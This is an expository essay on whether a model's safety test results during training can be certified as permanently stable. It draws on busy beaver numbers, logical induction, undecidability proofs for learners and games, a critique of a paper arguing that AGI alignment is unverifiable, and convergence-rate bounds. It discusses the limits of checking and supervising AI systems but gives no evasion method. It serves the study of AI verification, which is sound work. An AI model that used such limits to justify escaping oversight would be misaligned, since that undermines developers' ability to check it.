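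Neri and Powell (2023), in *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities*, prove the same for a slight variant, which they describe as essentially folklore. They also show that the problem affects theorems that people use. Many proofs that an algorithm converges rely on an inequality relating its distance from the target at one step to the distance at the previous step, the step size and an error that tends to zero. They show that sequences satisfying this inequality need not have a computable rate of convergence unless one assumes more about them. They use this to explain why the usual convergence proofs for subgradient methods, which are relatives of the gradient descent that trains neural networks, don't yield rates. Their subgradient example concerns convex functions, which are much better behaved than a language model's loss, but even there a theorem that training converges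 may give no information about when it does.

### How long a small program can look settled

The busy beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show that even small, simple programs can have such long delays. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Ten short instructions completely describe a machine with five states.

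BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Suppose a test passes while the five-state machine that reaches this value is still running, and fails from the step at which it halts. An evaluator who tests every 1,000 steps sees 47,176 passes in a row, followed only by fails. The passes last for about 33 times as many steps as the first training stage of Olmo 3.

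The proof also shows what an evaluator can gain from having the program. Any five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever, so for programs of this size and kind, a long enough run of passes is a certificate. To establish this, Blanchard and colleagues had to settle 181,385,789 machines. They wrote programs that settled all but 13, and proved separately that each of those 13 never halts. One of the 13, Skelet #1, goes through more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos before it enters an endless loop, which is too many steps for anyone to have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

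This success doesn't extend to a general rule. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) proves that no program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, because one could then decide whether any program halts by running it for that many steps. The paper also proves that BB(n) eventually outgrows every computable function. For any computable waiting rule f, such as "wait 10^n steps for a program with n states", a program can compute f(n) and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. It needs a fixed number of states to compute f and roughly log n more to write down n, which is far fewer than n states in total when n is large. So for every large enough n, f(n) steps is too short a wait for some program with n states.

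Running times become enormous with as few as six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the six-state record as of November 2026 belongs to a machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025. It halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. In the bound, the value of a tower of eight tens sets the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second sets the number of tens in a third, which is the bound itself.

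In a comment on Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the busy beaver researcher Shawn Ligocki explains how such small machines run for so long. The record holders compute a fast-growing function, divide the result by a small number, halt if the remainder is a particular value, and otherwise repeat with the new, larger number. The function is roughly multiplication by a constant for the five-state champion, and it builds a tower of powers for the six-state one. Each round takes much longer than the one before, so the machine spends nearly all its time in the last few rounds, and you can't tell from the earlier rounds which remainder will come up.

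No real computer has the time or memory to run this busy beaver to the end, and people disagree about whether this makes such results irrelevant to real training runs. Researchers can design training procedures that simulate a busy beaver, but a busy beaver is not itself a training run.

### The last fail

Halting is a rather special kind of change, because a halted machine never does anything again. Aaronson proposed a variant in the 2020 survey that matches the developer's question more closely. One of the machine's states is a "beep" state, and the machine beeps whenever it enters that state. If a beep stands for a fail, a machine that beeps only finitely often is eventually stable, and its last beep is the last fail. The beeping busy beaver number BBB(n) is the latest step at which any such n-state machine beeps for the last time.

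BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver* gives BBB(3) as 55 and BBB(4) as 32,779,478, the latter proved by John Carrino with the proof assistant Coq. A four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, but the last fail of a four-state machine can come more than 32 million steps in. With five states, it can come after more than 10^14,006 steps. No program could compute BBB(n), even with a device that answers halting questions, which fits with eventual stability being at Σ2, one level above halting.

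People who search for these machines run into the developer's problem in practice. A simple method is to run many programs for a while, note when each state last occurred, and pick out those in which some state seems to have stopped occurring. A commenter on Aaronson's post *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* reports that this produces many false positives, because often the program has not returned to that state yet.

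### Programs that nobody can settle

Evaluators also can't certify some six-state programs that they understand completely. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Antihydra. Its behaviour can be described using two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. If b is even, the machine adds 2 to a and replaces b with 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd, the machine halts if a is 0; otherwise, it subtracts 1 from a and replaces b with (3b + 3)/2. The first five pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36).

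Antihydra therefore halts only if odd values of b at some point outnumber even ones by more than two to one. If b were odd or even at random, like a coin toss, a would rise by 0.5 per move on average, and a return to 0 would become extremely unlikely as a grew. BusyBeaverWiki calls Antihydra "probviously" non-halting, meaning that a probabilistic argument strongly suggests it never halts. But the values of b aren't random, and as of October 2026 nobody had a proof.

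Antihydra is one of many undecided six-state machines. One list of them still had 608 entries on 30 October 2026, after its compiler had merged equivalent ones, and BusyBeaverWiki reports that searchers had run every undecided machine for at least 10 trillion steps. Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system that studies such machines and proves exact rules for how they behave. For eleven of them, it found previously undocumented rules that reduce each machine to a short piece of arithmetic. These rules make the eleven machines much better understood, but whether they halt is still an open question.

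An evaluator could rely only on proof, using a search that lists every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and returns "settled" when it reaches a proof that the verdicts never change again. If the axioms prove only true statements, every such answer is a valid certificate. The search would succeed for many training programs, but it can't succeed for all of them. Aaronson describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are sound, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove that it does. Blanchard and colleagues cite a version with 748 states. Stronger axioms would settle whether that machine halts but leave the question open for others, so the evaluator would keep needing new axioms, with no systematic way of finding them.

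### Logical induction

When a statement can't be proved, a well-founded probability might be enough. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements such as "this program halts", and revises it day by day as a slow theorem prover produces results. The paper compares these probabilities to prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

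This requirement alone implies that the probability of every statement converges. Suppose the price of some statement kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back forever. A trader who bought one share at each low and sold it at each high would gain at least 20 cents per swing, without ever risking more than the price of a share. Endless swings would bring unlimited profit, which the requirement rules out. The swings must therefore end, but the argument doesn't show when.

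Garrabrant and colleagues say in their introduction that their algorithm's good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds". They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's probabilities and how fast those probabilities converge, but leave it to others to quantify.

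They also prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can compute a function f that gives, for every provable statement and every tolerance ε, a day after which the statement's probability stays above 1 − ε. The proof resembles the one for Specker's sequence. If a program could compute f, someone could take any statement and search in parallel for a proof of it and for a tolerance ε and a day after f's bound on which its probability is at most 1 − ε. If the statement is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its probability converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore determine whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do for every statement.

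This rules out a single computable deadline for all provable statements, but it doesn't make learning slow in every case. If an efficient program generates an endless list of machines that all halt, then by day n a logical inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that the nth machine halts, with the probability approaching 1 as n grows. This holds even if the machine takes far longer than n days to halt. The inductor can also form sensible expectations about a machine that never halts, even when this can't be proved. Its probability that such a machine ever halts stays above zero, but for any computable function f, however fast it grows, its probability on day n that the machine halts within f(n) steps tends to zero.

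The evaluator would therefore grow more confident that no fail will occur within any computable length of training. But the theorem doesn't give a day by which the probability of such a fail will be small. Garrabrant and colleagues say the reasoner puts such machines in a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some long-running machines that do eventually halt.

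## Results showing that training itself can be undecidable

Researchers show that a model's behaviour during training can be undecidable by a reduction from the halting problem. They take a program M and design a training run that carries out M's computation, so that the model's behaviour changes if M halts and stays the same if it doesn't. A method that could predict the behaviour of every training run would then determine whether any given program halts, which no method can do.

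What we can learn about training from such a proof depends on where M is encoded. If any program counts as a learning algorithm, it is easy to put M into the training code. It is harder to make gradient descent, or a simple learning rule that nobody designed for the purpose, carry out M's computation.

### A learner that waits for a program to halt

Sehra, Flores and Montañez (2021), in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, took the easier route. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every learning algorithm and data set, whether the learner will underfit forever. A model underfits when it has picked up too little from its training data to do well even on that data. The paper defines this in terms of information. The information that a learner transfers from a data set d to a model g is

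log₂ [ p(g | d) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | d) is the probability that the learner produces g from the data set d, and p(g) is the probability that it produces g before the data set is known. The model underfits if this number is smaller than the complexity of the data set. The complexity is the number of bits needed to write out the data, or to write a program that labels every example correctly, whichever is smaller.

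The proof uses a data set with only one example. Suppose the example has four features and a label, each of them 0 or 1, and five coin tosses decide their values. There are then 32 equally likely data sets, and it takes 5 bits to write one out. Given a program M and an input for it, the learner works as follows:

1. It starts with a model that outputs 0 for everything. The learner produces this model whatever the data, so both probabilities are 1 and the information transferred is 0 bits. The model underfits.
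2. It runs M on the input.
3. If M halts, the learner memorises its example. The new model gives the correct label for the example's features and the opposite label for all other features. Each of the 32 data sets leads to a different model, so p(g) is 1/32, p(g | d) is 1, and the information transferred is 5 bits. The complexity of the data is at most 5 bits, so the model no longer underfits.

The learner therefore underfits forever exactly when M never halts, so a method that could predict underfitting for every learner would solve the halting problem.

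In this version, the learner can't finish its second iteration until M halts. If M never halts, training hangs after the first model and there are no later checkpoints to test. An easy fix is for the learner to run one step of M in each training step and keep the old model until M halts. The run then produces an endless series of checkpoints, which are all the same unless M halts.

With this repair, the construction also covers the developer's verdicts. Suppose the first model refuses the harmful request and the second complies. Then every verdict is a pass exactly when M never halts, so no method can confirm, for every run in which M never halts, that there will be no fail. If M is a beeping machine and the model fails the test at each beep, not even a halting device could decide eventual stability for all of these runs.

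Sehra and colleagues adapted their method from a 2020 paper in which Bashir and colleagues proved the same for overfitting, where a model captures noise as well as real patterns. Neither proof rules out success in particular cases. Sehra and colleagues say that any method for predicting underfitting will apply to only some algorithms, sometimes be wrong, or sometimes fail to finish. They think exact answers may be possible for learners with fixed capacity, and they leave open whether one can bound the probability of underfitting.

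The learner in the proof is also very strange, because its data doesn't affect how long it waits and it learns everything in a single step. One could fairly object that the proof only shows that a programmer can hide a hard computation in the training code, which was not in doubt.

### Gradient descent that follows a Turing machine

This objection has less force if the computation takes place in the weights and only gradient descent changes them. Welper (2020) shows how to arrange this in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, while studying whether a network can always be redesigned so that it trains well. Suppose some algorithm can compute good weights for a network from its training data. Welper builds a larger network containing the original and proves that gradient descent on the larger network gives the original exactly those weights. If a Turing machine takes 1,000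 steps to run the algorithm, gradient descent takes 1,001.

The construction uses a simplex, which is a triangle or tetrahedron generalised to any number of corners. In the first version, the simplex has one corner for each configuration of the Turing machine, meaning its state, the contents of its tapes and the positions of its heads. Some of the network's weights specify a point in the simplex, and training starts at the corner for the machine's starting configuration. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, varies over the simplex. Welper shapes it by choosing its value at each corner and halfway between each pair of corners.

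Suppose a machine goes from configuration A to B to C and then halts. The following heights would work:

| Place | A | halfway from A to B | B | halfway from B to C | C | halfway from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

Welper uses the Frank–Wolfe method, a form of gradient descent for weights that have to stay inside a fixed region. Each step moves the weights towards the corner in whose direction the loss falls fastest, and a step size of 1 takes them all the way there. From A, the loss falls towards B and rises towards C, so training moves to B. From B, the loss falls towards C and rises towards A, so training moves to C. From C, the loss rises in every direction, so training stays there. The weights go through the same configurations as the machine, in the same order.

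To choose these heights, Welper runs the machine from every configuration and counts the steps until it halts. Configurations that are closer to halting get a lower loss. Whoever builds this network therefore has to finish the machine's computation before training can repeat it. The network is also impossibly large. For a machine with |Q| states and d tapes of τ cells each, the simplex needs

|Q| × 2^(dτ) × τ^d

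corners. With 10 states and two tapes of 20 cells, that is about 4.4 × 10^15. Welper calls this version of the result "questionable", because layers of that size could simply store the right answer for every possible input.

A second version needs a width of only about

2^d × |Q| + 2dτ

which is 120 for the same machine. (Both versions need some further width to read in the labels of the training data.) The corners now represent only the machine's state and the symbols under its heads, and separate weights store the tapes and the positions of the heads. Extra terms in the loss make gradient descent write the right symbols, move the heads and read the next symbols.

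The loss is less orderly in the smaller network. In the first version, the loss never rises, and anyone who knew the heights could work out how many steps were left. In the second, the machine can return to the same state and symbols many times with different tapes, so the loss can't be lower at each visit. It stays within a fixed band while the machine runs and drops below the band when the machine halts, so an evaluator watching the loss would see no steady progress before the drop.

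Welper uses this drop to connect the simulation to ordinary training. The first training step copies the labels into the weights, where the machine can read them. While the machine runs, the large network's output comes from the part that simulates the machine. Once the loss falls below a threshold, a switch makes the output come from the original network instead, using weights taken from the machine's tape.

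None of this makes training undecidable, because Welper's theorem assumes that the machine halts on every input and never uses more than τ cells of tape. The tape limit alone makes halting decidable. A machine with a limited tape has only finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one, and if it repeats one, it loops forever.

Undecidability requires dropping both assumptions, which the smaller network makes possible. Its loss depends only on the machine's table of instructions, so a designer can write the loss down without knowing whether the machine halts. Welper notes that there could "in principle" be infinitely many weights for the tapes and heads, which would give the machine an unlimited tape. The step-by-step proof still works, so gradient descent would follow the machine for as long as it ran, and the loss would drop below the threshold only if the machine halted.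 Deciding whether training ever meets its stopping criterion would then mean solving the halting problem.

The result would apply to gradient descent, but on a very unusual network. This setup needs an unlimited number of weights, connections designed to block gradients, a hand-built loss and a starting point exactly on a corner. Welper says the construction is not intended for practical use.

*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) also proves an undecidability result, without simulating training. It shows that the "training problem", deciding whether any choice of weights fits the data well enough, is undecidable for networks whose units compute sines. A developer who knew that good weights existed still wouldn't know whether gradient descent would find them, or whether the model's behaviour would stay the same afterwards.

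### Learning in games

Sehra and colleagues design a learner around the machine, and Welper designs a network around it. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, use a standard learning rule and put the computation into the game that it learns to play. The rule is called the replicator dynamic, and biologists also use it to model evolution. It describes a population in which each member plays one of several strategies. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. If x_i is the share of strategy i and A is the table of payoffs, the share changes at the rate

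dx_i/dt = x_i × [ (Ax)_i − xᵀAx ]

where (Ax)_i is what strategy i earns against the current population and xᵀAx is the population's average.

Suppose 50% of the population plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Paper beats the half that plays rock and loses to the fifth that plays scissors, so it scores 0.3 on average. Rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2, and the population's average is 0. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while the other two shares shrink.

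Computer scientists use a step-by-step version of this rule, called multiplicative weights, to choose repeatedly among options. Games are also a natural model for training in which several learners affect one another, such as a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them.

Andrade and colleagues prove that there is a game in which the replicator dynamic is Turing complete. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines this property using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. For each starting configuration of the universal machine, one must be able to compute a starting point and a region such that the system's path enters the region exactly when the machine halts. The proof reaches such a game in four stages:

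1. Three whole numbers describe the machine's configuration. If the tape reads 3 1 4 with blanks (zeros) on either side, and the head is on the 1, the first number is 41, for the digits from the head rightwards in reverse order. The second is 3, for the digits to the left, and the third is the number of the machine's state.
2. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu had found polynomial differential equations whose solutions follow these numbers from one configuration to the next. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas had turned them into equations for a point that moves on the surface of a sphere in 18-dimensional space, using polynomials of degree 58.
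3. Andrade and colleagues extend these equations to the space around the sphere, so that nearby paths are drawn to its surface, and shift everything so that all 18 coordinates are positive. The equations are now a special case of the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how populations of different species affect one another.
4. A theorem from the team's earlier work converts any such equations into the replicator dynamic for some game, with no approximation.

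The game needs at most about 1.25 × 10^17 strategies. Andrade and colleagues expect far fewer would be enough, because they did not try to count carefully.

Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every starting point and region, whether the population in this game ever reaches the region. The game and the learning rule are fixed, and only the starting shares and the region depend on the program. So an evaluator could know exactly how this population learns and still have no general method for predicting where it will go. If reaching the region means failing a test, the evaluator can't always determine whether the population will ever fail.

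Andrade and colleagues also conclude that convergence to an equilibrium is undecidable, but their proof doesn't establish this. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Andrade and colleagues rely on the fact that reaching an equilibrium is a special case of reaching a region, which is undecidable, but a special case can be easier than the general problem. For example, halting is undecidable for programs in general but trivial to decide for programs without loops. The regions in the proof represent halted configurations of a machine, and nothing in the proof puts an equilibrium there. Proving the conclusion would require a game in which the population approaches an equilibrium exactly when the machine halts. In another version of the paper, Andrade and colleagues are more careful and write only that getting close to an equilibrium "is a special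 case of reachability".

The proof also needs continuous time, whereas real training proceeds in steps. A single step of multiplicative weights with step size η departs from the continuous path by an amount of order η². Covering a fixed stretch of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so a small enough η keeps the total error over that stretch as small as needed. But the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. One can therefore choose a suitable η if the machine is known to run for at most k steps, but no choice is certain to be small enough if its running time is unknown.

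So in discrete time the paper proves only that, for every k, some step size allows multiplicative weights to simulate any machine whose halting is settled within k steps. Running such a machine for k steps shows whether it halts, so this result does not establish undecidability. Andrade and colleagues leave the full discrete case as an open question that probably requires new techniques, and it appears to remain open as of December 2026.

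There are reasons to expect multiplicative weights to be Turing complete too. Discrete systems are often less regular than continuous ones, and can be chaotic in dimensions too low for continuous systems to be chaotic. Other researchers have simulated Turing machines directly with discrete systems since the early 1990s. Andrade and colleagues also ran multiplicative weights on a game designed to imitate a well-known chaotic system, and the path kept its intricate shape over 10,000 steps, even with a fairly large step size. The difficulty is also specific to this approach. In Welper's construction, each step of gradient descent lands exactly on a corner, so no error builds up.

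### Whether a safe system stays safe after an update

A developer might settle for predicting whether a model that is safe now will still be safe after the next update. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can predict this in general. In the paper's framework, an AI system is a program, and a safety property is a condition on the outputs the program gives for its inputs. An update rule is an algorithm that turns each program into another one. A system that updates itself repeatedly produces a series of programs, much like a series of checkpoints.

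The theorem applies to any safety property and update rule that meet three conditions:

- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after an update.
- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- If two programs behave identically, they also behave identically after an update.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita derives this from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It also follows from the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M and, if M halts, then behaves like the safe program that the update makes unsafe. If M halts, the new program is safe before the update and unsafe after it. If M never halts, the new program outputs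 nothing, so it is unsafe both before and after. An algorithm that could always determine whether the update changes a program's status could therefore determine whether any given M halts, which is impossible.

Ordinary training doesn't meet the third condition. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a × b, where a and b are its weights, behaves the same with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 2 and b = ½. But for small steps, gradient descent changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the two models behave differently after the update. The theorem as it stands therefore doesn't cover gradient descent, although it may cover systems that rewrite themselves after examining only their own behaviour.

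Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a system will stay safe after an update, even given that it is safe now. A second conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats continuing change as part of what makes an AI system general, and so concludes that only "narrow" AI can be certified permanently.

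The first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Some of the programs in the proof are unsafe from the start, and the problem may become easy without them. It becomes easy in the paper's own example, where a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes its outputs for all inputs except 0. No program is safe after this update, so an algorithm that is given only safe programs can always correctly predict that they won't stay safe.

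A counterexample refutes the second conclusion. Suppose a system is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, where input 0 might be the request for nerve agent instructions and output 0 a refusal. Each update changes the system as follows:

- On input 0, the new system first works out what the old one outputs on input 1. If that is 7, the new system outputs 1, which is unsafe. Otherwise, it gives the old output for input 0.
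- On input 2, it adds 1 to the old output.
- On every other input, it does the same as before.

This update rule meets all three conditions. A program that never outputs anything still outputs nothing after the update, because on input 0 the new program waits forever for the old output on input 1. A program that outputs 0 on input 0 and 7 on input 1 is safe, and the update makes it unsafe. The new outputs depend only on the old outputs, so two programs that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. The theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its safety status.

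Now take a system that outputs 0 on input 0, 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 2:

| Updates so far | Output on 0 | Output on 1 | Output on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| n | 0 | 1 | n |

No update ever changes the output on input 1, so that output is always 1 and never 7. The output on input 0 therefore never changes either. This short proof certifies that the system is safe after every future update, even though its behaviour changes with each update and never settles.

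The theorem and the certificate are compatible because a question that is undecidable for programs in general can be easy to settle for a particular program, as with halting. Under this update rule, no general method can predict whether programs known to be safe now will still be safe after the update. For example, one such program outputs 0 on input 0 and, on input 1, runs M and outputs 1 if M halts. After the update, it is safe exactly when M halts.

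The paper's argument about supervision also applies a result about programs in general to particular programs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second general AI system to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on never yields a guarantee, because each supervisor's reliability is undecidable. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular supervisor is reliable, and a developer would need only one supervisor with such a proof.

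Another of the paper's results is sounder. Suppose a checker tests a system on finitely many inputs after each update and approves it if every output is correct. Some series of systems is correct on exactly those inputs and wrong on all others, so the checker approves every system in the series. This is much the same problem that the auditor with a table of results faces, with untested inputs in place of untested training steps. The proof in the counterexample avoids the problem because it uses the update rule as well as a few outputs.

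The system in the counterexample is simple, but the proof would also work for a general one because it uses only the outputs on inputs 0 and 1. On inputs from 3 upwards, the system could run any program, so it could be a universal computer. The update rule could also transform the outputs on all inputs from 2 upwards in much more complicated ways without affecting the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the update rule to a few permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve itself. The rule in the counterexample can still make other systems unsafe, but to certify this one, an evaluator only has to prove that no update will ever change its answer on input 1.

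## The view that a proved rate of convergence makes certification possible

In optimisation theory, the mathematics behind training methods such as gradient descent, researchers often prove limits on how far future updates can move the weights. With such a limit, an evaluator can use one or two checkpoints to certify that a model has settled, without waiting for a long run of passes. These proofs work well for simple functions, but getting usable numbers from them is much harder for a network with billions of weights.

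### Moves that shrink by a fixed factor

An update is a contraction if there is a number q below 1 such that, for any two sets of weights, the distance between them after the update is at most q times the distance before it. Each move is then at most q times as long as the previous one. If the last move had length d, the later ones have lengths of at most qd, q²d, q³d and so on, which add up to at most

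q/(1 − q) × d

With q = 0.9 and a last move of 0.001, the weights can travel at most another 0.009, however long training continues.

For example, the loss ½w² has slope w, and each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times this slope from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with 0.9w. When w goes from 0.01 to 0.009, the last move is 0.001 and the remaining distance to the limit, 0, is exactly 0.009.

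The two checkpoints can be many steps apart. If a single step is a contraction with q = 0.999, then 1,000 steps together are a contraction with q = 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. By the same formula, the limit is no further from the latest checkpoint than 0.58 times the distance between the last two. Every later step brings the weights closer to the limit, so the bound also holds between future checkpoints.

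Small moves alone prove much less. Suppose the nth move has length 1/n and all the moves go in the same direction. The move at step 1,000 is again 0.001, but the sum of the moves grows without limit. The weights travel another 6.9 between step 1,000 and step 1 million, and another 6.9 by step 1 billion. Each move is shorter than the one before, but the ratio of each move to the previous one approaches 1, so no fixed q below 1 bounds that ratio at every step.

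The evaluator also has to prove the value of q, not just measure it. For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss ½(u² − v²). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies u by 0.9 and v by 1.1. If training starts at u = 1 and v = 10^−10, the 45th step moves the weights by about 0.001, and every move until then has been almost exactly 0.9 times the one before. The formula would put the limit within 0.009 of the current weights. But v keeps growing and passes 1 at step 242. The point u = v = 0 is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and training can stay near such a point for a long time before leaving.

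### Certifying Newton's method from a single point

For Newton's method, one point can be enough. This method looks for a zero of a function f, a point where f(x) = 0, by replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x) again and again. Someone who wanted to find a point where training would stop could apply it to the slope of the loss. Smale (1986), in *Newton's Method Estimates from Data at One Point*, studied what the function's values and derivatives at one point reveal about all the later steps. The resulting test, known as alpha theory, uses three numbers. For a function of one variable they are:

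- β = |f(x)/f′(x)|, the length of the next step
- γ = the largest value of |f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)/(k! f′(x))|^(1/(k−1)) for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, which measures how sharply the function bends (f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth derivative)
- α = β × γ

Hauenstein and Sottile (2010), in *alphaCertified*, state that if α is less than (13 − 3√17)/4, about 0.1577, Newton's method converges from x to a zero no more than 2β away. After k steps, the error is at most (1/2)^(2^k − 1) times the original error, so five steps shrink it by a factor of at least 2 billion.

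Suppose f(x) = x² − 2, which has a zero at √2, and x = 1.5. Then β is 0.083, γ is 0.333 and α is 0.028, so the test certifies that there is a zero within 0.167 of 1.5. The actual distance is 0.086. At x = 1, α is 0.25 and the test fails, even though Newton's method converges from there as fast as the theorem requires. Hauenstein and Sottile suggest taking a few more steps in such cases and testing again. Here one step leads to 1.5, which passes.

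The test can't accept an α of 0.25. For f(x) = x², α is 0.25 at every point except 0, and each Newton step only halves the error, which is far slower than the theorem guarantees.

This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that finitely many results fit infinitely many continuations, because the evaluator here knows f. When f is polynomial, only finitely many of its derivatives are nonzero, and Hauenstein and Sottile use its degree and coefficients to calculate an upper bound for γ. When their program does this in exact arithmetic, its output is a mathematical proof.

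The calculation takes a lot of computing power. In *Effective alpha theory certification using interval arithmetic*, Lee (2024) took almost two and a half hours to certify 20 solutions of a system with 14 variables in exact arithmetic, but only 0.41 seconds when tracking an upper and lower limit for each number instead. But Newton's method on a model with 1.6 billion weights would need a matrix with about 2.6 × 10^18 entries at every step, and developers train language models with methods that need only the gradient.

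### How the loss limits the remaining movement

The gradient, written ∇f, is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. Its length, ‖∇f‖, measures how steep the loss is. Write g for the loss gap, the difference between the current loss and its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, as Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, define it, requires a positive number μ such that, for all weights,

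‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μg

The loss can then be nearly flat only where it is close to its minimum, which rules out saddle points and poor local minima. The loss doesn't have to be bowl-shaped. Boris Polyak introduced the inequality in 1963 to prove that gradient descent converges quickly. In the same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz independently showed that a more general version holds near any critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) of any analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. The general version has the form

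‖∇f‖ ≥ c × g^r

where c is positive and r is at least ½ and less than 1. With r = ½ and c = √(2μ), it is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

This inequality limits how far gradient descent can still travel:

1. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement, and the learning rate η is at most 1/L. Each step then lowers the loss by at least (η/2) × ‖∇f‖².
2. Now consider g^(1−r) instead of g. Its graph flattens as g grows, so when g falls by some amount, g^(1−r) falls by at least (1 − r) × g^(−r) times that amount. Each step therefore lowers it by at least (1 − r) × g^(−r) × (η/2) × ‖∇f‖².
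3. By the inequality, g^(−r) × ‖∇f‖ is at least c. So each step lowers g^(1−r) by at least c(1 − r)/2 times η‖∇f‖, which is the length of the step.
4. Since g^(1−r) can't fall below zero, the total length of all later steps is at most

2g^(1−r) / (c(1 − r))

The remaining movement is therefore at most a constant times a power of the current loss gap, g. Gupta and colleagues use the case r = ½, where the bound is √(8g/μ). For the loss ½w² at w = 0.009, μ is 1 and g is 0.0000405. The bound is then 0.018, twice the actual distance.

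The bound depends heavily on the exponent r. If the loss gap is one millionth and c is 1, the weights can still travel at most 0.004 when r = 0.5, 0.25 when r = 0.75, and 5 when r = 0.9. At r = 1 the argument gives no bound. For example, the loss e^(−w) satisfies the inequality with r = 1, and under gradient descent w grows without limit while the loss tends to zero.

### The constants an evaluator would need

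To use the formula, an evaluator needs values for c, r and L, as well as the loss gap. The gap is hard to determine for language models, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest loss a given model could reach. If the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds everywhere, the gap is at most ‖∇f‖²/(2μ), so the remaining movement is at most 2‖∇f‖/μ. A developer could then measure the gradient at one checkpoint instead of the gap, and would otherwise need to know only μ and L.

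Łojasiewicz's theorem establishes that suitable values of c and r exist near each critical point, but it doesn't give those values, which can differ from one critical point to another. The inequality also holds only within some distance of the critical point, and the theorem doesn't give that distance either. An evaluator who knew it could check whether the weights' remaining movement is too short to take them out of the region. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers have used path-length bounds in this way to prove that the training of some deep networks stays in a region where it converges quickly.

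Saddle points also limit the local version. Near a saddle point, g has to be the current loss minus the loss at the saddle point, and step 4 assumes that this difference never becomes negative. In the example with u and v, the loss falls below its value at the saddle point once v is larger than u, and after that the local version no longer restricts where the weights go.

### What the convergence theorems cover

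Until recently, convergence was hard to prove for neural networks, even without useful constants. Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, proved it for a network with one hidden layer learning a constant function, such as outputting 3 for every input. They give an explicit condition on the learning rate, which a developer could check before training, but no rate at which the error shrinks.

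Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, cover far more. Their theorem, from July 2026, applies to eleven optimizers, including Adam, a popular method that adjusts the size of the update separately for each weight. It covers fully connected networks of any depth if their activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is analytic. GELU, a common choice, qualifies. The learning rate at step n has to stay within fixed multiples of n^(−ν), for some ν above ¾ and at most 1. If the weights remain bounded, they converge to a critical point, and there is a number ρ such that

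(distance to the limit)^ρ ≤ ρ / (1 + 2^(−ν) + 3^(−ν) + … + n^(−ν))

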